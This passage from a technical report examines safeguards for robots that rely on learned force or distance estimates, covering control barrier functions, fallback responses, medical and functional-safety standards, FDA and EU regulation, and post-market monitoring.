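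Barber and Pananjady show that the ordinary method often still works on average when readings depend on earlier ones. In their simulations, the method lost more reliability when errors were related over more readings, and less when the calibration set was larger. If errors are related over 100 readings, the method should therefore lose much less reliability with a calibration set of 10,000 readings than with one of 1,000. But this analysis does not cover a lasting change in the patient or device, and failures can still cluster even when the average is correct.

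Online methods widen the bound after a failure and narrow it after a run of successes, so they need the true value soon after each prediction. Software that predicts where an instrument will move can get that value from the next video frames. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees (2026)* similarly predicts where a person's joints will be and passes the predictions to a robot's safety system as conformal regions. A force estimator has no true value to check its predictions against during surgery.

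Recalibrating before each operation would help with a new device. In a few minutes, a test rig could press a new catheter sensor against a reference sensor 199 times and calculate a bound for it. That bound would account for the sensor's individual errors, but not for the effects of the patient's tissue or the way the catheter bends inside the body.

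## Independent safeguards and the robot's response to a rejected estimate

Some bad estimates will pass both the OOD detector and the uncertainty threshold, so the robot needs safeguards that still work when the estimate is wrong. When the robot rejects an estimate, it also needs a safe way to continue or stop without it.

### Ranking safeguards by what they share

A safeguard that shares less with the learned estimate is less likely to fail at the same time. The table starts with the safeguards that share least.

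| Safeguard | What it shares with the learned estimate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical force limiter or speed cap | Almost nothing | Harmful forces below the limiter's setting; slow movements that go too far |
| Second physical sensor | Power supply, mounting, sometimes software | Forces outside its range or away from its position |
| Physics-based plausibility check | Joint readings and the estimate itself | Wrong estimates that are physically possible |
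| Second network | Usually training data and labels, often inputs | Whatever the shared data lack |

A mechanical limiter, such as a slip clutch, needs no software. The clutch transmits force up to a set level and then slips, whatever the network's output. In a surgical robot, though, the clutch would probably sit at the motor, where it has to carry the load from friction and cable tension as well as the force on the tissue. Suppose friction and cable tension take up between 2 and 10 N, depending on the movement, and the surgeon needs 3 N at the tip. The clutch then has to transmit at least 13 N, so the tip can press with 11 N when those losses are only 2 N. This limit would prevent the worst accidents, but not an injury that begins at 5 N.

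A speed cap doesn't limit the force either, but it gives other safeguards more time to act. Zhang and colleagues also describe energy tanks, software budgets that cap the energy a robot can put into its surroundings. A tank that calculates this energy from motor torques and joint speeds doesn't need the network.

If a second force sensor disagrees with the learned estimate, the robot can't determine which is right, so it should apply the force limit to the higher value. This increases the number of false stops. If each source alone would cause a false stop in 10% of operations, independently of the other, using both would raise the rate to 19%.

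A plausibility check compares the estimated force with the force that the robot's movement implies. Suppose the softest tissue that the tool might touch has a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm. After the tool has pushed in by 2.4 mm, the force must be at least 1.2 N, and it must keep rising as the tool advances. An estimate stuck at 1.2 N therefore fails the check once the tool moves past 2.4 mm. In the example tissue, which has a stiffness of 1 N/mm, the true force at that depth is only 2.4 N, so there is still time to stop.

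The same check would miss the earlier error on stiff tissue, where the network returned 2 N and the true force was 5.4 N. If the tool had moved the tissue by 2 mm, the check would require an estimate of at least 1 N, so the 2 N estimate would pass.

### Two networks with the same gap

If two independent safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous approaches, both miss the same approach only 1 time in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same data miss far more. Suppose 99% of dangerous approaches involve familiar tissue, on which each network misses 0.1%, and the other 1% involve unfamiliar tissue, on which each misses 90%. Each network then misses about 1% overall. Even if the networks' misses on unfamiliar tissue are independent, 81% of those approaches get past both. That is 0.81% of all approaches, so adding the second network removes less than a fifth of the misses.

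Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Here the cause is a gap in the training data, and different starting weights or a different architecture won't fill it. Errors in the labels can have the same effect. If the reference sensor read 10% too low during data collection, both networks will have learned to estimate 10% too low.

A second network is more useful if it has different inputs, and preferably different training data. In Chua and colleagues' tests on red silicone, the image network failed but the joint-signal network did not, so a limit acting on the higher of the two estimates would probably have kept working. Combining both inputs in one network made the estimate worse on this material, so keeping the networks separate may be safer.

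### Switching to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the robot while a monitor checks whether the robot's behaviour is still safe. If the check fails, a simple controller takes over and brings the robot to a safe state. Because the simple controller does only this, engineers can check it much more thoroughly than a learned one.

The robot has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, address this by predicting where a backup controller would take the robot from its current state over a fixed period. The current state counts as safe only if the whole predicted path is safe and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For a needle near the retina, the backup controller could simply brake, so the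 needle could approach only while braking would still stop it in time.

However, the prediction starts from the estimated state, so a wrong distance can make the software switch to the backup manoeuvre too late. The manoeuvre itself should also avoid the learned estimate where possible. For example, the robot can withdraw 2 mm along its path of entry using only its joint encoders, which measure its own position, whereas withdrawing until the retina is 2 mm away would require the distance it has just rejected.

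### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts the robot gradually as it approaches a boundary, instead of stopping it at a single trip level. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The robot may then make only movements that satisfy

*dh/dt* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary, *h* is zero and the robot may not go any further. The software usually takes the command from the surgeon or planner and changes it as little as it can to satisfy the inequality.

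Suppose a needle is a distance *d* from the retina and must stay at least 0.4 mm away. The designer sets *h* = *d* − 0.4. If the needle moves towards the retina at speed *v*, then *dh/dt* = −*v*, and the inequality becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.4)

With α = 2 per second, the needle may move at up to 2 mm/s when it is 1.4 mm away, 1 mm/s at 0.9 mm, and not at all at 0.4 mm. The inequality means that *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), which stays positive if *h*(0) is positive. The needle therefore never crosses the 0.4 mm boundary, provided the distance is correct and the robot follows its speed commands.

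If the estimator reads 0.5 mm too high, the software allows 1 mm/s at a true distance of 0.4 mm and 0.2 mm/s when the needle touches the retina. It would not stop the needle until 0.1 mm beyond the surface. If the estimate is stuck at 1.1 mm, the average training distance in the earlier example, the needle may keep advancing at 1.4 mm/s. In both cases the inequality holds for the estimated distance but no longer protects the patient.

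Cosner and colleagues simulated this kind of failure with a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle, whose position estimate was wrong by 0.4 m. The vehicle left its safe region after 3 s, even though its controller used a barrier function with a backup controller. A robust version, which adds a margin for estimation error, kept the vehicle inside. For the needle, a robust version would be *v* ≤ α(*d̂* − *e* − 0.4), where *d̂* is the estimated distance and *e* is the largest over-reading. The designer still has to find a value for *e*, which is the same allowance as in the trip distance.

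*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates a learned model's worst-case error to the density of its training data. This may give a useful bound near that data, but the data are sparse around unfamiliar inputs.

Large error bounds also cause problems. Rober, Jia and How (2026) report in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that methods that add a margin at the estimated position tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Methods that look for a movement that is safe from every possible position become too cautious, especially when it is unclear which side of an obstacle to pass. A four-legged robot using one of the paper's own methods, in which a network sets the margin, crossed an obstacle field despite position errors under which a standard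 barrier function had failed to prevent a collision. But the learned margin has no formal guarantee, and the network still needs an error bound as an input.

Barrier functions for contact forces are harder to design than those for distances. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when a tool makes contact, sticks or starts to slide, so a single barrier function often stops being valid at these transitions.

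### A suturing robot with a hand-placed boundary

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines an ensemble of networks with a barrier function in a simulated suturing robot. Each network proposes the needle's next movements from the camera image and the arm's position. The networks learned from about 100 demonstrations by a scripted expert given the true positions of the needle and the entry point.

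The system is supposed to return control to the surgeon if the networks disagree much more than they do in familiar conditions. Separately, a barrier function keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid that a person places around the wound, so that the robot can't pull the needle out and tear the tissue.

The ensemble clearly responded to a bad camera angle and to movement of the practice tissue after the needle had entered it. It was slower to detect a dropped needle. In the illustrated run, the needle fell at step 8 and the ensemble detected this at step 30. The researchers suspect that the practice tissue or the robot arm was hiding most of the needle, so its absence hardly changed the image. This is a common-cause problem, because every network received the same image.

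The researchers displayed these detections but let the robot continue, so they did not test the hand-over to the surgeon. The detection threshold might also cause too many interruptions, because the 5% significance level they used should flag about one familiar decision in 20 if the calibration is right.

The researchers tested the barrier function only on a recorded movement, because the simulator couldn't run the necessary speed controller more than once a second. It kept the needle tip inside the ellipsoid when the recorded movement would have taken it outside.

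The boundary doesn't depend on the ensemble, so it could still act if all the networks produced the same dangerous movement. But it needs the position of the needle tip, which a da Vinci robot calculates from encoders at the motor end of its cables, and slack in the cables makes this position inaccurate. The ellipsoid must also be in the right place. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the surgeon could draw it, or that computer vision could align a plan made before the operation. If the vision system used the same camera as the ensemble, the two protections would no longer be fully independent.

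### A policy confined to its training data

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, used barrier functions to keep a surgical robot close to the demonstrations in its training data. Their controller uses a network to predict how the instrument will respond to each command, and this network is reliable only near those demonstrations. If *s* is the instrument's current position and orientation, and *s*₀ is the nearest demonstrated one, the barrier function is

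*b*(*s*) = *R*² − ‖*s* − *s*₀‖²

The first barrier function falls to zero when the instrument is a distance *R* from the nearest demonstration. A second barrier function keeps the instrument out of a no-go zone, such as one around a blood vessel. Both include margins for errors in the network's predictions.

The researchers tested four tasks in simulation, with a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone, and ran each combination 60 times. The table shows four of the results for two kinds of learned policy, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a diffusion model trained to imitate demonstrations.

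| Task and no-go zone | Policy | Collisions without barriers | Collisions with barriers | Task completed without a collision, with barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle, cylinder | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Picking up a needle, cylinder | Diffusion | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Retrieving gauze, cylinder | Diffusion | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Moving a block between pegs, sphere | Diffusion | 100% | 0% | 97% |

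The barriers eliminated collisions in all eight combinations of task and zone with reinforcement learning, but some collisions remained with the diffusion policy. The mathematical guarantee rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. The needle-picking results also show how much barriers can restrict a robot. The diffusion policy rarely entered the zone, but it completed the task safely in only 12% of runs.

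Hu and colleagues then ran ten trials on a da Vinci Research Kit. The reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone in every trial without the barriers and in none with them. The result with the barriers is encouraging, but ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The barrier checks only the instrument's position and orientation, so confining the robot in this way wouldn't solve the problem of unfamiliar tissue. An instrument in a familiar position above unusually stiff tissue would still pass the check. The region may also be rather large, because the researchers set *R* to 0.5 on a scale that mixes position and rotation, while their reference paths were only 0.3 to 0.75 m long.

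The researchers also gave the controller the position of each no-go zone, but plan to detect the zones from images. The second barrier would then also depend on a learned estimate, and an error in a zone's estimated position could let the instrument enter the zone.

### Slowing, holding, withdrawing and handing over

Once the robot has rejected an estimate, the mildest response is to slow down. This suits short disturbances, such as a few bad scans, because the robot can carry on when the readings recover. Slowing down can be harmful when the instrument has to keep pace with moving tissue. For example, a tool that follows the beating heart may pull on the tissue if it falls behind. Slowing a hot cautery tip can also make the burn deeper.

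The robot's next step is to hold still, but this can injure a patient who moves. Suppose a needle is 0.4 mm from the retina and the patient's head moves 0.5 mm towards the needle. If the robot holds the needle rigidly, the tip enters the retina. An arm that yields to small forces might do less damage, although the force needed to injure the retina may be too small to move the arm. The robot could instead follow the eye's movement with a tracker that doesn't use the OCT probe.

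Withdrawing the needle may be safer than holding it in a moving eye, provided it leaves along the path it entered by. Withdrawal is dangerous when the instrument is attached to tissue. Forceps gripping the bowel would pull it along, and a curved needle halfway through a stitch could tear the wound. Before withdrawing, the robot therefore needs to check whether its jaws are closed and whether a needle is in the tissue.

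Handing over to the surgeon is the most drastic response because the robot gives up all control. It is harmful if the surgeon isn't ready, or if the hand controls don't match the instrument's position and the instrument jumps when the surgeon takes hold. The robot should usually reach a stable state first and stay in it until the surgeon confirms the hand-over.

The safe response to a rejected estimate depends on the phase of the operation, so the designer has to choose a response for each phase rather than one fixed order of responses for the whole operation. A robot might hold still while its needle is outside the eye, withdraw when the needle is near the retina, and hold still and call the surgeon when it is halfway through a stitch. The robot should identify the phase without using the estimate it has just rejected.

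### Prosthetic hands and powered legs

The software in a prosthetic hand classifies the user's muscle signals or muscle movements as intended gestures. When the classification is uncertain, the hand can often respond safely by ignoring the command. *Big data in myoelectric control* explains that uncertain gestures are rejected because doing nothing is better than doing the wrong thing. There are exceptions, such as when the user is trying to let go of something hot.

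Rejecting too many gestures makes the hand frustrating to use. *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions* compares three rejection methods for a hand controlled by tactile sensors. A method based on the entropy of a network's output gave the highest accuracy on ambiguous motions, but it rejected more than 30% of the trials of motions it was meant to recognise. Another method checked whether several simple classifiers made consistent decisions. It rejected fewer trials, and its rejections were more often correct.

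A designer can also choose the threshold based on how well people can use the device. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* notes that Robertson and colleagues did this instead of relying only on errors in recorded data. The same approach might suit a surgical robot, where a threshold that works well on recordings may still cause too many false stops.

Doing nothing is more dangerous for a powered leg. Tourk and colleagues' ankle exoskeleton switches off during unfamiliar movements. They chose an ensemble to detect them because it did better on recorded data than autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. When people wore the device, it switched assistance on and off with an F1 score of 89.3 out of 100, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms.

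People who can walk without assistance can probably cope when an ankle device switches off. But a person whose knee can't bear weight could fall if an exoskeleton removed its torque while that leg was on the ground. The device could instead reduce its torque gradually, or wait until the other leg is carrying the weight. Waiting would require an estimate of where the wearer is in the step, which may be the estimate the device has just rejected. A pressure switch under each foot could provide some of this information independently. A mechanical damper could also let the knee bend slowly without any estimate, although the wearer might still need something to hold on to.

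### A robot that calls for help

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues tested whether an ensemble could predict a robot's failure at a task and call a person in time. The robot, a da Vinci Research Kit, had to pull a piece of tissue into a given shape. The ensemble's five networks, trained only on a simulated soft box, received the tissue's current shape, the target shape and the grasping point. Each network proposed a movement, and the robot made the average of the five movements.

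In trials on chicken muscle, the ensemble completed all 20 in which the grasping point and target shape suited its training, but only one of 15 in which the grasp was poor, the target required a sequence of different movements, or the tissue had an unfamiliar shape.

The amount of disagreement between the networks did not separate successes from failures well. The change in disagreement after the first movement was much more useful, because disagreement usually fell further in successful trials. The researchers used 30 trials to set thresholds for this change, one for position and one for rotation. If disagreement did not fall far enough, the robot asked a person to finish the task by remote control.

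They then ran 20 trials on chicken muscle and 20 on bovine tissue, all outside the body, using the same thresholds for both. The robot alone would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials.

| Threshold used | Failures predicted | Unnecessary calls in the other 19 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 |
| Either one | 20 of 21 | 9 |

With the position threshold, the share of failed tasks fell from 52.5% to 5%. Much of this improvement came from human help, which the robot called for in 23 of the 40 trials. The sample is also small, so two misses in 21 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%. A task counted as failed if the tissue didn't reach the target shape, so the results don't show whether the robot would have called for help before injuring anyone. Because the thresholds apply only after the first movement, they can't catch a problem that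 begins later, such as a slipping grip.

Unnecessary calls matter too, because they may distract the person from another patient or robot. The researchers include this in the quantity they want to minimise:

missed failures + *p* × unnecessary calls

where *p* is the chance that an unnecessary call causes a failure elsewhere. For the position threshold, this comes to 2 + 4*p*, and for calling when either threshold is crossed, 1 + 9*p*. The second option is better only if *p* is below 0.2.

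The thresholds did not transfer well to every task. In ten trials with two arms, one under human control, the position threshold produced seven calls when only one was necessary. The rotation threshold produced only the necessary call, but a single failure is too few to show how reliable it is.

The researchers also tried Monte Carlo dropout, but the network with dropout failed all ten trials in conditions like those it was trained on. Randomly switching off units evidently disrupted the robot's movements, so the later experiments used only the ensemble. A designer could avoid this problem by using the ordinary network to control the robot and running dropout separately to estimate uncertainty.

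### Taking over in time

In the tests with the position threshold, the person completed every task the robot handed over. But the tissue was on a bench, with no patient who might move or bleed. Thompson and colleagues did not report how long the person took to respond. They plan to study hand-overs in both directions, including when people feel confident about giving control back to the robot.

The time a surgeon has to react depends heavily on the robot's speed. In the force example, the force rises from the trip level to the harmful level in 0.18 s at 10 mm/s, but even someone waiting for a simple signal needs about 0.2 s to press a button. At 2 mm/s, the surgeon would have 0.9 s, which might be enough to press a stop button but probably not to look at the tissue, understand the problem and correct it. At both speeds, the robot itself has to stop the rise in force before it hands over control.

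A designer can test the hand-over with surgeons who don't know when the robot will call them to take over. The test should record how long they take to gain control, the highest force during the hand-over, and whether they choose the right correction. It should also include calls after long periods without a fault, when surgeons may be paying less attention.

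## Evidence for regulators and monitoring in use

Before selling a robot whose safety limit relies on a learned sensor, the manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that the limit is safe enough, even though the sensor's estimate will sometimes be wrong. Safety engineers do this with a safety argument, a chain of claims and evidence leading from the hazard to the remaining risk. Writing down each claim lets a reviewer dispute it separately.

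### A safety argument for the 5 N limit

The table applies this to the example in which harm begins at 5 N. The test results are invented.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Forceps can tear the tissue at forces above 5 N | Injury thresholds for this tissue and tool |
| Limit | The robot stops when the estimate reaches 3.2 N | Allowances of 0.8 N for under-reading and 1 N for the delay in stopping |
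| Expected failure | On stiffer tissue, the camera-based network reads too low or stays near 1.2 N | Tests on silicone of several stiffnesses |
| Test evidence (**weakest link**) | The limit works on patients' tissue | 300 dangerous approaches on 60 healthy pig specimens, with no misses |
| Safeguard | A separate estimate from joint signals stops the robot if the network reads too low | One approach on each specimen with the network's output fixed at 1.2 N, with no misses |
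| Remaining risk | Both protections miss in at most one operation in 200 to 4,000, on tissue like that tested | The calculation below |

When counted by specimen instead of by approach, the results for each protection are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%. Suppose one operation in ten includes a dangerous approach. At a 5% miss rate, both protections would miss in about one operation in 4,000 if they fail independently, but could miss in one in 200 if they fail on the same tissue. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence that the protections fail independently, as well as that each one works.

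The weakest step in the argument is applying results from healthy pig tissue to patients, because neither figure covers scarred bowel. The manufacturer could test the limit on diseased tissue removed from patients, or exclude patients with known scarring from the robot's approved use. Exclusion is cheaper, but surgeons sometimes discover scarring only during the operation.

### What the medical standards require

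ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, covers most of the steps in this argument. Under its 2019 edition, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks and checks that the measures work. The manufacturer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one.

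It does set an order for reducing risk, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A warning in the manual that surgeons should not rely on the limit in scarred tissue is therefore the last resort.

ISO 14971 applies to every hazard, including a wrong estimate on unfamiliar tissue, but it has no specific requirements for OOD inputs and no method for estimating how often they cause harm. If nobody can estimate that probability, the manufacturer has to base its decision on the possible consequences. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is stricter because manufacturers have to assume that software will fail when they classify it by risk.

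Two further standards cover the robots themselves: IEC 80601-2-77 for surgical robots and IEC 80601-2-78 for rehabilitation robots. Both date from 2019 and have since had amendments. They build on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, which requires the manufacturer to identify the device's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a powered leg frame, this might include supporting the wearer. (The rehabilitation standard excludes artificial limbs, so it does not apply to prosthetic hands.)

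Neither robot standard sets a test for out-of-distribution inputs. IEC 60601-1 requires equipment to stay safe after any single fault, but a fault analysis can easily overlook a learned sensor's errors. When a network's estimate is too low on stiff tissue, for example, no part has broken and the software is running as written. A manufacturer should probably treat a wrong estimate as a fault anyway and show that the robot stays safe when it occurs.

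### Why hardware failure rates don't transfer to a network

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, sets targets for how often a function may fail dangerously. Most safety functions of industrial robots must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, according to *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article from the robot maker Universal Robots. This limit corresponds to safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of the standard's four levels. The target applies to the whole function, including any external safety equipment.

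IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, but its targets are tempting to use as a benchmark. In the example, if operations last two hours and one in ten includes a dangerous approach, there are 0.05 dangerous approaches per hour. To keep dangerous failures below one per million hours, the limit must miss fewer than one in 50,000 of these approaches. By the rule of three, showing this would take 150,000 independent dangerous approaches without a miss.

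Adding up the failure rates of the camera, computer and brakes can't replace those tests, because such rates describe only random hardware failures. Identical parts wear out at different times, so records from thousands of them give a rate that also applies to the next one, and a backup can take over when one breaks.

A network's errors are systematic, meaning that the same input gives the same wrong output every time, on every robot that runs the same version, so a second computer running the same network repeats the error. How often the error occurs depends on the patients, so no single rate describes the network at every hospital. If the network fails on scarred bowel, a hospital where one patient in five has scarring will have 20 times the failure rate of a hospital where one in 100 does.

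IEC 61508 handles systematic faults through the development process, with reviews, strict coding rules and tests that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "stop at 3.2 N" to a line of code, but can't trace "read correctly on scarred tissue" to particular weights in a network. The standard's 2010 edition mentions AI mainly to advise against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

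ISO/IEC's later *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, deals with AI directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned force limit belongs to the first group, and the joint-signal safeguard can belong to the second if it contains no learned model. TR 5469 discusses changes in the data after training, so it addresses the OOD problem more closely than the other standards do. As a technical report, however, it can describe methods but can't impose requirements.

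ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, is meant to add requirements. According to the project description for its first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, these will cover risk factors, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples, but was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the series is final, a manufacturer can use TR 5469 to structure its work but can't claim that following it proves the limit is safe.

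### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives more detailed steps for the part of the argument about the network. A team at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, and each ends with a written argument and the evidence for it. For the force estimator, they might look like this:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the robot, the operations it will perform and the safety requirement that the network has to meet, such as never reading more than 0.8 N too low at true forces from 2 to 7 N.
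2. **Requirements.** It turns this into measurable targets for performance and robustness, for example with each type of tissue, tool and lighting.
3. **Data.** It shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If the requirements include scarred tissue and the recordings don't, the gap appears here.
4. **Training.** It justifies the choice of model and the way it was trained, using test results from development.
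5. **Verification.** It tests the finished model on data that the developers have not used, preferably with different people in charge.
6. **Deployment.** It tests the model inside the robot and checks during use that conditions match the assumptions in the first stage.

If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. This order helps because the team must define the operating conditions before collecting data, which makes a gap harder to explain away later.

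AMLAS takes its safety requirement from an analysis of the whole robot, so it can't show whether 0.8 N is the right allowance. The team also judges the data against its own description of the operating conditions. If nobody thinks of scarred tissue in the first stage, it will be missing from the requirements, the data and the tests, and the argument will still look complete.

### The United States

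In the United States, the FDA has final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, but its guidance on the evidence for the AI itself is still a draft. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of a device. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it recommends that manufacturers submit a description of the device, validation of its performance and a risk management plan, and that the labelling explain the AI's limitations. For a force limit, those would include the tissues and tools it hasn't been tested on.

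In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked this guidance as a draft, "not for implementation". The FDA had put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. According to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the agency publishes B-list documents as resources permit, so the guidance may remain a draft for some time.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and issued another version in August 2025. Such a plan describes which changes the manufacturer will make to an AI device and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The final guidance has a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory professionals.

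FDA guidance is not legally binding, though a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to explain why. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The paper also has little bearing on a network that outputs a force.

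### The European Union

A surgical robot in the EU must meet the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent organisation called a notified body usually has to assess it before sale. The regulation requires devices with software to perform reliably and repeatably in their intended use, and manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single fault. Neither the regulation nor the technical standards have a specific rule for inputs that differ from the training data.

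The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including AI used as a safety component of a medical device that a notified body must assess. These duties include risk management, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale. They were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI-enabled medical devices remain within the high-risk rules.

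The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component" to AI systems whose intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and it excludes software that solely assists the user. A network that stops the robot at 3.2 N clearly qualifies. The same network may not qualify if it only displays the force, though it could still be high-risk if it is a medical device in its own right. This gives manufacturers a reason to describe a force estimate as user assistance. If they do, a reviewer should check that the safety argument doesn't rely on the estimate to prevent injury.

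A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a robot model before the new rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear from the Omnibus's introductory text whether retraining a network counts as such a change. If it does, a manufacturer might delay a useful safety update to avoid a new assessment.

The European Parliament and Council require the European Commission to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act's risk management with that of other product laws by August 2027, and guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. The Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection.

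### Monitoring after release

Once hospitals use the robot, the manufacturer can collect data on patients, tools and habits that its tests left out. It usually can't measure how often the safety limit fails to trip when it should, because the true force is unknown in surgery. A few hospitals could use instruments with built-in force sensors to provide a reference measurement, but elsewhere the manufacturer has to rely on indirect signs.

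A manufacturer can look for problems by tracking how often the robot rejects an estimate, broken down by hospital, tool and software version. Suppose rejections stop 5% of operations overall, but 4 of the first 20 at a new hospital. At the usual rate, the chance of four or more is only 1.6%. But if the manufacturer monitors 30 new hospitals, there is a 38% chance that at least one will have a result like this by luck. The result is a good reason to review the recordings, but not to withdraw the robot. If all four operations used the same new forceps, the forceps are a likely cause.

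A fall in the rejection rate after a software update also needs an explanation. The new software may handle more kinds of tissue, or it may assign higher confidence to its outputs without being more accurate.

The robot should also log near-trips, for example whenever the estimate passes 2.6 N without reaching 3.2 N. Each record should contain the tool, the software version, and the camera images, joint signals and estimates from several seconds before and after the event. Many near-trips at one hospital may mean that its surgeons pull harder or that the network's estimates are too high there. Very few may point to a more serious problem, such as an estimate stuck at 1.2 N, which would never come near the limit.

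For the same reason, a log that starts only when the network's estimate is high misses the most dangerous errors. The robot should also record cases in which the joint signals indicate a high force but the network doesn't, along with a random sample of ordinary work.

The log should record every time someone overrides the limit or raises its trip level. A hospital that has switched off the limit will report no false stops, and without a record of the change, its data would wrongly suggest that the limit was performing very well.

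### Retraining without moving the limit

New recordings are useful for retraining, but a retrained network can change the force at which the robot trips even if nobody edits the trip level. If the old network was accurate at 3.2 N and the new one reads 0.3 N lower, a trip level still set at 3.2 N acts at a true force of 3.5 N. The average error may have improved at the same time, so the usual test results won't show the change.

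To detect whether an updated network would stop the robot at a higher force than the old one, the manufacturer needs a fixed set of recorded approaches that it never uses for training, with forces measured by a reference sensor. It runs both networks on these recordings and compares the true force at which each would have stopped the robot, separately for each tissue and tool. If the new network would have stopped the robot at a higher force for any tissue or tool, the manufacturer should lower the trip level or reject the update.

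Each new network should also be compared with the first approved version. If the rules allow each update to raise the true force at the stop by 0.1 N, ten updates could each pass and together raise it from 3.2 to 4.2 N. The force would then peak at 5.2 N, above the harmful level, even without an unusual error.

Retraining also changes what a given uncertainty value from the network means, and a detector that uses the network's features will score the same image differently. The manufacturer therefore has to recalculate the uncertainty and detector thresholds and the allowance for under-reading. It is safest to give the network, detector, thresholds and trip level a single version number, so that a hospital can't install a new network with old thresholds and can return to the previous set if problems appear.

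A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. If developers try 50 networks and release the one that does best on it, that network may just happen to suit those recordings. Adding new specimens regularly reduces this problem, provided the old ones stay in the test for comparison.

### What adverse-event reports can and can't show

Public reports of injuries and malfunctions are another source of evidence, but they rarely show what an AI component did. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the device's first three years or so on the market, and at least 100 after the manufacturer added machine learning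 in 2021.

At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about the instruments' position. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

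The rise from eight reports to 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI made the system more dangerous. The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but the rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons also used the system nine times as often. The reports don't include how often surgeons used it. Several reports may also describe the same incident, and publicity can prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

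The reports also do not identify which part failed. According to the manufacturer, the machine learning identifies the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The complaints mostly concern the position of the instruments, which a separate tracking system may have measured. To find the cause, an investigator would need the recorded positions, the software version and the scans from each operation.

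Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Of these, 115 (about 8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. AI can't be blamed for all the others, but some may involve it without mentioning it, because a surgeon who sees a wrong position on a screen can't tell which part of the software produced it. Manufacturers can also disagree with the person who filed the report. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that only one was correct.

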